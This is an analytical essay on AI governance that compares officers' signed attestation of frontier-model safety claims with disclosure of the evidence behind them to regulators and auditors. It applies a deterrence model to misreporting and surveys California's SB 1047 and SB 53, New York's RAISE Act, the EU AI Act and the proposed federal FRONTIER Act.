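# Signed attestation and full disclosure as ways to hold frontier AI developers accountable

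## What is being compared, and how each tool is meant to deter

Signed attestation and full disclosure are two ways for a regulator to get true statements about safety from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Under signed attestation, also called certification, a named person signs a statement that certain facts are true or that the company has met certain duties, and can be punished by law if the statement is false. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives to sign for their companies' accounts. Under full disclosure, the company gives the evidence behind a claim to a regulator or reviewer who can check it.

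Suppose a developer is about to release a model and states: "our tests show this model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon."

With attestation alone, the regulator receives roughly a single page giving the claim, the model version, the signer's name and position, and an assurance that the signer has made reasonable enquiries and knows of nothing that would make the claim false. The regulator learns nothing more about the model, but can hold the signer responsible for the claim.

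With disclosure, the regulator receives an evidence package: the run logs, the transcripts of the model's answers, the test code and settings, and the internal reviews. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives an idea of how much information a one-sentence attestation summarizes. Developed in consultation with 23 experts, it is a 28-item checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. A report that meets the standard explains which threat the test bears on and what score would rule the danger in or out. It gives the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version and the number of runs, and it compares the model with human experts or explains why it does not. It also records how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion.

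Any of these details can invalidate the claim. For example, if the testers left the model's safety training and filters in place, a low score may show only that the model declined to answer. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item and still have run a weak test. A reviewer with the full package could at least notice that the test was weak.

### What a developer might sign for

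The claim about biological weapons rests on an evaluation result, the measured outcome of a test of a model's capabilities or behaviour. Developers also produce two broader kinds of document, safety frameworks and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a framework covers the whole organisation, while a safety case covers one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

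Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary model. The objective is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable of such harm, and the evidence includes an evaluation report with its methods, results and test script. The scope is release through an online interface to anyone with a free account. To complete the case, a developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

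A developer can sign a statement of fact about a past result, such as "the model answered 31 of 100 questions correctly", or about its own conduct, such as "we followed our framework". It can also sign a judgement, such as "the system is safe enough", but a prosecutor will find it much harder to show that a judgement was a lie.

### Lies, omissions, selections and mistakes

Misrepresentation takes three forms. The simplest is a false statement, such as an officer stating that the tests showed no serious help when they did. A misleading omission leaves out a fact that changes the meaning of a true statement, such as the fact that filters were running during the test. In selective reporting, every reported result is true, but the developer has chosen results that together give a false impression. A misrepresentation usually has legal consequences only if it is material, meaning important enough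 to affect the decision of the person relying on the statement.

Under American securities law, whether investors can sue over an omission can depend on the kind of omission. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. A United Nations agency capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5%, and investors complained that the company had never discussed the cap. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule the investors relied on covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence. Investors cannot sue over silence under this rule, even if another regulation required the company to speak, unless the silence makes something the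 company did say misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, can still enforce the disclosure requirement itself.

A frontier developer that reports nothing about biological testing is in a similar position. An officer's signature covers only the statements above it, so attestation does little about omissions unless the law specifies what the officer must state.

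Selection is harder to spot than either, since a reader can check every sentence and find nothing wrong. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a clear case on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their scores would have varied by chance, and the highest would have overstated the model's quality. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though they also ran their own experiments and simulations to confirm the effect. The Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, not how dangerous the model is. In a safety test, a developer would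 instead be tempted to publish the lowest of several scores. McCaslin and colleagues mention one version of this, in which a developer reports only the results from models with safeguards already applied. Such a model may prove more dangerous than it looks once users find ways around the safeguards.

People can sign false statements by honest mistake, so many laws include a knowledge requirement, which means they punish a signer only on proof that the signer knew, or in some laws had reason to know, that the statement was false. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, for instance, forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

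### Who sees the evidence

Disclosure to a regulator differs from publication. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that reports to regulators be as complete as reasonably possible, and accepts redactions in the public summaries to protect intellectual property or public safety. Biological testing is an obvious case for redaction, because details that help a reviewer judge the danger may also help an attacker.

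The developer can also disclose to an independent examiner, meaning an auditor, evaluator or licensed verifier outside the company who inspects the evidence and reports on it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a limited form of this, in which the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in its public report. Several developers already share many test details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

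How much an examiner sees and how much the public learns are separate decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving examiners access much like an employee's and lists four options for publication: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The examiner might have read the same files in all four cases. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. A month later, when both companies had already committed to letting evaluators in, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

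### When does a lie pay?

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to compare tools like these. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by doing something else. Becker writes the expected utility as

P × U(Y − f) + (1 − P) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, P the overall chance of conviction and U the value the person places on each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − P × f, and the offence pays whenever Y is larger than P × f.

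For a false safety claim it helps to split the chance of conviction in two. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities, starting with the chance of being caught and then the chance of conviction once caught. So a person misstates knowingly when

G > p × q × L.

G is how much more the person gains by lying than by telling the truth, perhaps through a bonus or an earlier launch. The chance that someone finds the falsehood is p, and q is the chance that a prosecutor can then prove the person knew the statement was false. L is the personal loss that follows, such as a fine, a prison term or the end of a career.

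Attestation mainly raises q and L. An officer who has signed for a specific claim cannot easily say later that it was someone else's responsibility, and the penalty applies to the officer as well as the company. Disclosure mainly raises p, because outside experts can read the transcripts and rerun the code. How far p rises depends on those experts, so a regulator with nobody able to read the package gains little from having it.

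In an invented case, the gain is 4 and the personal loss is 20, in any unit of money. Without either tool, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1.

| Arrangement | p | q | L | Expected loss | Does a lie worth 4 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Attestation alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Disclosure alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 6.0 | No |

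In this example, the tools deter only when used together. Attestation multiplies the expected loss by five and disclosure by three, so together they multiply it by fifteen. These numbers are made up to show how the factors multiply. If the gain were 1, either tool would be enough by itself, and if it were 10, even both together would not deter.

The example also shows the limits of each tool. If q stays at 0.1, even certain discovery raises the expected loss only to 2.0. If p stays at 0.2, even certain proof of knowledge raises it only to 4.0, which equals the gain. A legislature could instead raise the penalty, and with attestation alone any L above 40 would deter. In Becker's model, doubling the penalty makes up for halving the chance of conviction if a person is indifferent to risk. On Nagin's reading of the evidence, however, the chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than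 the severity of the punishment, and lengthening sentences that are already long seems to add little or nothing, which would favour disclosure. But the studies concern street crime and unpaid fines, and executives may well respond differently. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk react more to the size of a penalty than to its likelihood, and an executive with a fortune and a reputation to protect could easily be one of them.

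### What the model leaves out

The inequality describes a person who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. It does not cover honest error, nor does it cover self-deception, which may be the more common problem. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2011) examined 49 firms that had faced SEC enforcement over their accounts. Just over a quarter of the cases were consistent with an intent to defraud. In the rest, the first misstatement was fairly small and possibly unintentional, as one would expect from overoptimistic executives, and the misstatements grew after earnings disappointed. The sample contains only firms that the SEC pursued, and the evidence that these executives were overconfident by character was mixed, although two larger samples did link overconfidence to enforcement.

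The same could happen at an AI developer. A team that believes its model is harmless might read an ambiguous biological test as reassuring. The company announces the result, then finds it awkward to report a worse one three months later. Threatening the signer does little to prevent the initial misreading, when there is no guilty knowledge to prove. An outsider who reads the evidence with no stake in the team being right has a better chance of catching it.

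The two tools would also overlap more in practice than they do in the model. An evidence package contains internal reviews, which may show who was told what, so disclosure may raise q as well as p. In the invented case, disclosure alone would deter once it raised q above one third. Discovery can also harm an officer even when nobody proves knowledge. Nagin notes that arrest alone can damage a person's social and economic standing, and an officer whose safety claim is publicly discredited may lose a job without any trial. The formula therefore gives p too little weight.

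There are three competing positions on how to use these tools. Supporters of attestation argue that officers who face personal punishment will find out what the tests showed before they sign. Supporters of disclosure answer that a signature is worth little if nobody outside the company can check the claim. Others would have an independent examiner see the evidence and sign for what it shows, because much of the evidence must stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement.

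## What frontier AI laws and bills make developers sign and hand over

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each frontier developer to sign for its safety work every year, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since adopted laws that require developers to publish documents and forbid false statements, but don't require an officer to sign. The European Union relies mainly on disclosure to a regulator. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have outside auditors and verifiers sign.

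### SB 1047: from perjury to a statement of compliance

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the version of 20 March. Under that version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify that conclusion, with its reasons, under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to adopt a list of safeguards and certify its compliance every year, and only the chief technology officer or someone more senior could sign. Both certificates went to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology.

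By 5 June 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) expressly required the annual certificate to be signed under penalty of perjury too. The developer had to state in it what hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, the results of the capability tests, and how likely the developer's own safety protocol was to prove insufficient. A separate certificate, also under penalty of perjury, was due soon after release and had to include the specific methods and results of the tests. The June bill therefore combined signed attestation with disclosure, since the state would have received much of the information behind the signature, though not the run logs or transcripts.

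The officer would have signed for facts (test results and compliance) and for a judgement (an estimate of the remaining risk). Critics focused on the judgement. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) answers that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not qualify. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove. On this account, the threat of perjury mostly serves to impress on people that they must tell the truth, although some opponents feared that an ambitious prosecutor might use it aggressively.

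Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. Certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General because the Frontier Model Division no longer existed. The bill created no new criminal liability, and a false statement would fall under existing law on false documents submitted to a public agency. Brookings says that law imposes civil liability and doubts that the change made much difference, because perjury seldom leads to conviction.

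In the deterrence inequality, the amendment reduced L, the signer's personal loss, by removing the possibility of prison. It may have raised q, the chance of proving the case, because civil cases require less proof than criminal ones. It is unclear which effect would have been larger.

The version that the California Legislature passed still required the signature of the chief technology officer or a more senior officer, and in one respect it required more of the signer than the June text had. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, any testing done to support the statement, and the contact details of outside parties the officer had relied on. An investigator could have used this description to decide what to request and whom to call, and the officer would have found it harder to claim ignorance of a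 document listed there.

The passed bill gave the state several routes to the evidence as well:

- The developer had to keep records of its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, for as long as the model was available plus five years.
- It had to publish its safety protocol with redactions and show the Attorney General the full text on request.
- From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year, whose lead auditor would sign the report. The same rules on publication and access applied to that report.

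The main civil penalty applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, or theft of or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If an officer signed a false statement but no such harm or threat resulted, the Attorney General could not have collected that penalty and would have had to rely on the general law on false filings or on other remedies, such as an injunction.

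The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost instead of how people use them; the signature requirement was not the basis of his objection.

### SB 53: a ban on false statements without a signer

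In July 2025 Anthropic proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that large developers publish a safety framework, certify that they are complying with it, and name a corporate officer responsible for it. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Because the company would do the certifying, the proposal would require less of the named officer than SB 1047 would have.

California adopted the published framework and a ban on lying, but not the certificate or the named officer. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), became law exactly a year after the veto and has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their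 assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The state itself receives little. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests.

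Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted version on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so an official who doubts a redaction would need other investigative powers or a lawsuit to see the text.

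The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. As worded, it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. Good faith alone is not enough for the exception, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim that no careful person would have believed is not protected. As written, the law also does not require the state to prove that anyone knew the truth.

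In exchange for that low burden of proof, the penalty is small. The Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation from the company, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just large enough for these duties to apply. Amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk.

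Another weakness is that the transparency report only has to summarize assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. If a team ran an alarming test outside the framework, the developer has no specific duty to mention it, and the state would have to argue that the omission made the rest of the report misleading. An audit might reveal such a test. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis. The final law doesn't require audits.

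### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the ban on false statements, the good-faith exception and the grounds for redaction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again the clause names only large developers. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

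New York differs most in who receives the reports. They go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. They must also submit summaries of internal-use risk every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, the developer only has to inform the state of its schedule.

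A large developer must also have a current "disclosure statement" on file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but it includes no safety evidence. The developer renews it every two years or when something material changes. The primary contact is responsible for receiving the state's questions but doesn't vouch for the company's answers. If a developer submits false information, the office can act against it after notice and a hearing.

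The statement could become more than a registration form. The Act lets the office prescribe the statement's form and manner, requires the developer to include all the information the office asks for, and gives the office power to make rules. The office might use these powers to ask for a named officer's signature, although a developer could object that the legislature intended only a register of owners and contacts.

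Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Until then, outsiders who want to test a statement a company makes under any of these three state laws will mostly have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

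### The European Union: reports first, questions afterwards

The EU AI Act of 2024 entitles a regulator to much more information. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

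Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance through the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs up to its safety chapter gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Choosing samples at random makes it harder to show only flattering transcripts, provided the developer actually does so.

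The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public is entitled only to summaries of signatories' frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

If the report leaves doubts, Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand further documents and information. A company's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the response is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

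The fine for a misleading answer can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has to show only that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The fines fall on the company, and neither the Act nor the Code attaches a personal penalty to an executive's signature.

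### The FRONTIER Act: outsiders sign

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules for frontier developers, whose duties would grow with their size. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion.

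**Auditors.** Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would get access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify the results, and the developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy.

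**Verifiers.** A very large developer would also retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. While the auditor checks whether the company kept to its framework, the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unwelcome report or rewrite it after submission. The verifier's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

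The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the government that opinion and its own account of the main findings. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can see the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request. This comes close to full disclosure, and supporters of licensed verifiers would add that the government also gets an expert interpretation of the evidence.

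The bill does not require an officer of the developer to sign anything. Its registration section requires developers to provide only contact people, as in New York. The Secretary of Commerce could use emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. Individuals who wilfully violate an emergency order, or direct someone else to violate it, face up to ten years in prison, but this penalty does not cover lying in a report.

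The rules on false statements vary from document to document in ways that seem hard to justify:

- In a transparency report, a developer may not *knowingly* make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about a required subject. The second phrase should cover true but selective results, which is an improvement on a ban that mentions only falsehood. But the government must prove knowledge, and the rule does not extend to the company's other public statements.
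- In the account it sends after a verifier's assessment, a developer is liable for any material misrepresentation or omission, with no mention of knowledge.
- A verifier may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission. The bill sets no fine for doing so, although the verifier could lose its licence.
- The bill has no specific rule against false statements by the annual auditor, even though the auditor's signature certifies the results.

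Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. They could be sued only for death or serious physical injury, and the victim would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. So the person who signs would risk a licence and a reputation but, under this bill, little money. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about a material fact. It covers both developers' executives and verifiers, whether or not anyone signs, so a signature would mainly help to prove who made the statement.

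Under the bill, developers that break the transparency or verification rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A false report left uncorrected for a year could therefore bring penalties of more than $360 million. That maximum is much closer to European penalties than to Californian ones.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. A state probably couldn't revive SB 1047's requirement for an officer's signature, because a signed statement about a company's safety practices is a disclosure on a subject the clause reserves for the federal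 government.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no statutory duty to report and no statutory penalty for false reports.

The table compares the main instruments. It leaves out incident reports, which every law and bill listed requires in some form.

| Instrument | Who signs | What the authority receives | What the developer publishes | False statements and maximum penalty |
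|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Chief technology officer or above | Annual certificate; safety protocol; test methods and results | No general duty; the state publishes summarized findings | Perjury, a crime |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Chief technology officer or above; lead auditor | Annual statement; redacted protocol and audit report, with full versions on request | Redacted protocol and audit report | Existing law on false filings; the bill's own percentage penalty only after harm or imminent danger |
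| SB 53 (California) | No one | Summaries of internal-use risk | Framework; transparency reports | Materially false or misleading, unless in good faith and reasonable; $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No one, unless the office's form requires it | Summaries of internal-use risk; ownership and contact details | Framework; transparency reports | Same test as California; $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
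| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No one under personal penalty | Model Reports; further evidence on request | Summaries where necessary | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Lead auditor; verifier's lead partner | Verifier's reports; unredacted evidence on request | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audits and assessments | Test varies by document; $1 million per violation per day for developers |

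### A signature with the file behind it

California privacy law already requires an officer's signature under penalty of perjury. Under regulations in force since January 2026, businesses must assess the risks before they sell personal data or handle it in certain other sensitive ways. They must then send the California Privacy Protection Agency a short signed submission stating how many assessments they carried out and what kinds of personal information the assessments covered. The first submissions are due in April 2028.

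A member of the executive team who is directly responsible for the assessments and knows enough about them must attest under penalty of perjury that the business conducted them and that the submitted information is true and correct. The business has to hand over the full assessment reports only if the agency or the Attorney General asks for them, and it then has 30 days to do so.

The executive swears that the company did the work and described it truthfully, not that the data processing is safe. An official can check this by requesting the reports. This avoids much of the dispute over SB 1047, whose opponents imagined engineers going to prison for a bad forecast. But a poorly done assessment would still pass if it was complete and truthfully described, unless someone at the agency requested it and knew enough to see the flaws.

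## The case for officers signing personally

California's privacy rule forces one executive to find out whether the company did its assessments before swearing that it did. Supporters of signed attestation want the same for AI safety, because a chief executive can learn the truth more easily than any regulator. The executive can read any file, question any employee and tell staff to repeat a test. But an executive under pressure to release a model may prefer not to ask, since a bad answer could delay the release by months. If only the company is penalized for a false statement, the executive risks fairly little by staying ignorant. Shareholders bear the cost of a $1 million fine under SB 53, but an officer can't pass a prison sentence on to anyone else.

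Supporters also think it is fair to put the burden on officers. The classic version of this argument comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about adulterated and mislabelled drugs. The Court reasoned that someone has to bear the risk of a dangerous product, and that Congress preferred to place it on people who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves rather than on a helpless public.

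### What a signature changes in law

Suppose a law required a statement like this one, invented for illustration:

> I am the chief technology officer. I have read the biological test report for this model. After reasonable inquiry, I know of no test result, inside or outside that report, that contradicts its conclusion. I declare this under penalty of perjury.

An officer's signature makes one person responsible for a safety claim. The claim may pass through a test team, policy staff, lawyers and a press office, and each can say that someone else chose the wording. Once an officer has signed, a prosecutor still has to prove that the officer knew the claim was false, but only has to investigate what that one person knew.

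Under *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue a company for pure silence about an alarming test. The attestation's third sentence would replace that silence with an officer's signed denial: "I know of no test result." It would also cover tests run outside a developer's framework, closing a gap in SB 53.

The last sentence adds the threat of a perjury charge, but it barely changes the possible prison term. Federal perjury law applies to anyone who wilfully signs such a declaration without believing it, and the maximum is five years in prison. The general federal law against lying to agencies already carries the same maximum.

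Perjury law also has a large gap. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead. An officer who swore only that "the model answered 31 of 100 questions correctly", and left out a later run that scored 80, might well escape conviction. To catch selective reporting, the attestation has to cover omissions too. Sarbanes-Oxley does this for company accounts by requiring the officer to certify, based on the officer's knowledge, that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make its statements misleading.

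### "To the best of my knowledge" or "after reasonable inquiry"

An officer who signs "to the best of my knowledge" promises only that the statement fits what the officer knows. The fewer questions the officer has asked, the easier it is to sign truthfully. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so simply failing to ask isn't enough.

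The phrase "after reasonable inquiry" adds a claim about the officer's own conduct to the attestation. An officer who signs without asking anyone has lied about inquiring, and a prosecutor can prove that from emails and colleagues' testimony without showing what the officer knew about the model. The phrase is less effective against an officer who asked a few superficial questions and sincerely thought that was enough. That officer has not lied, so the law would also need a civil penalty for careless signing.

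| What the officer did | "To the best of my knowledge" | "After reasonable inquiry", with a civil penalty for carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of a contrary result | Liable for a lie | Liable for a lie |
| Thought one very likely and took steps to avoid learning of it | Probably liable, for wilful blindness | Liable |
| Never asked | Not liable | Liable for falsely claiming to have inquired |
| Asked a few superficial questions | Not liable | Liable for carelessness |
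| Asked properly, but a subordinate lied | Not liable | Not liable, though the subordinate may be |

Lawyers in American federal courts have worked under both kinds of wording. Until 1983, a lawyer's signature on a court filing certified that there was good ground for it "to the best of his knowledge, information, and belief". An amendment to Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules then added "formed after reasonable inquiry", and judges began to ask what a competent lawyer would have checked. Sanctions had been rare but became common, partly because of the new wording and partly because other changes in 1983 made them mandatory. They became so frequent that in 1993 the rule's drafters gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing without penalty.

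An AI law could spell out what a reasonable inquiry includes. It might require the officer to read the full test report, ask the test leads whether they had left out any runs, and ask whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. SB 1047, as passed, instead required the officer to describe what he or she had done to verify compliance.

### How the questions travel down a company

A chief technology officer can't personally check thousands of transcripts. Many American companies solve the same problem in accounting through sub-certification, in which the officer collects signed statements from subordinates before signing. Each subordinate answers a narrow question from direct knowledge. At a frontier developer, the head of biological testing might sign that the list of runs is complete and that the filters were off. An engineer might sign that the version on sale is the one the team tested.

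Suppose the head of testing writes "complete, except for two runs in May that scored higher" on a form for the officer. The officer can investigate, change the public claim, or sign despite the warning. If the officer signs anyway and the claim proves false, an investigator who finds the form has good evidence that the officer knew. The same form protects an officer who asked properly and received a false answer.

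American food and drug law makes that kind of protection explicit. Under the 1938 statute that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Dotterweich*, people who received goods in good faith could escape the penalties by producing their supplier's signed guaranty that the goods were not adulterated or misbranded. If an AI law treated sub-certificates the same way, officers might collect them mainly to protect themselves. It would be safer to treat them as evidence that an officer made inquiries, which a court could still find inadequate.

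Sub-certification also lets employees warn the officer by refusing to sign, without having to accuse anyone or go to the press. But the warning may go no further if the company can quietly find someone else to sign. A law could prevent that by requiring the file to record who declined and why, and by making the company tell the regulator when the usual officer does not sign.

The chain works best when the person at the bottom knows the facts. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that officers who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley may now be vouching for journal entries that an AI proposed. A developer that uses models to write or grade its safety tests would have the same problem. Its head of testing could truthfully sign for how the team set up and checked the grader, but might have read few of the answers.

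### What signing saves

A legislature can introduce a signature requirement almost immediately, since the regulator needs only a form and somewhere to file it. Outside review takes longer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a regulatory framework proposed by one frontier developer assumes an industry of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Signing therefore has a greater speed advantage over private auditing than over government assessment.

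A regulator also needs few experts to read signed statements. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours closer supervision, but warns that companies can pay far more than the public sector and that supervisors holding company information may become targets for hackers. A one-page statement contains no trade secrets and nothing that would help someone build a weapon, so the regulator has little to protect.

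The company takes on some of the work, because it has to run the internal inquiry. The regulator still needs experts, but only for the cases it investigates when it suspects a lie.

### Punishing the officer without proving a lie

Some laws hold officers responsible for what their company did, regardless of what the officers said about it. The American version is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which began with *Dotterweich*. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction although nobody had shown that he knew anything was wrong. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that courts should not punish an officer for an act he did not know about unless Congress has clearly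 said so.

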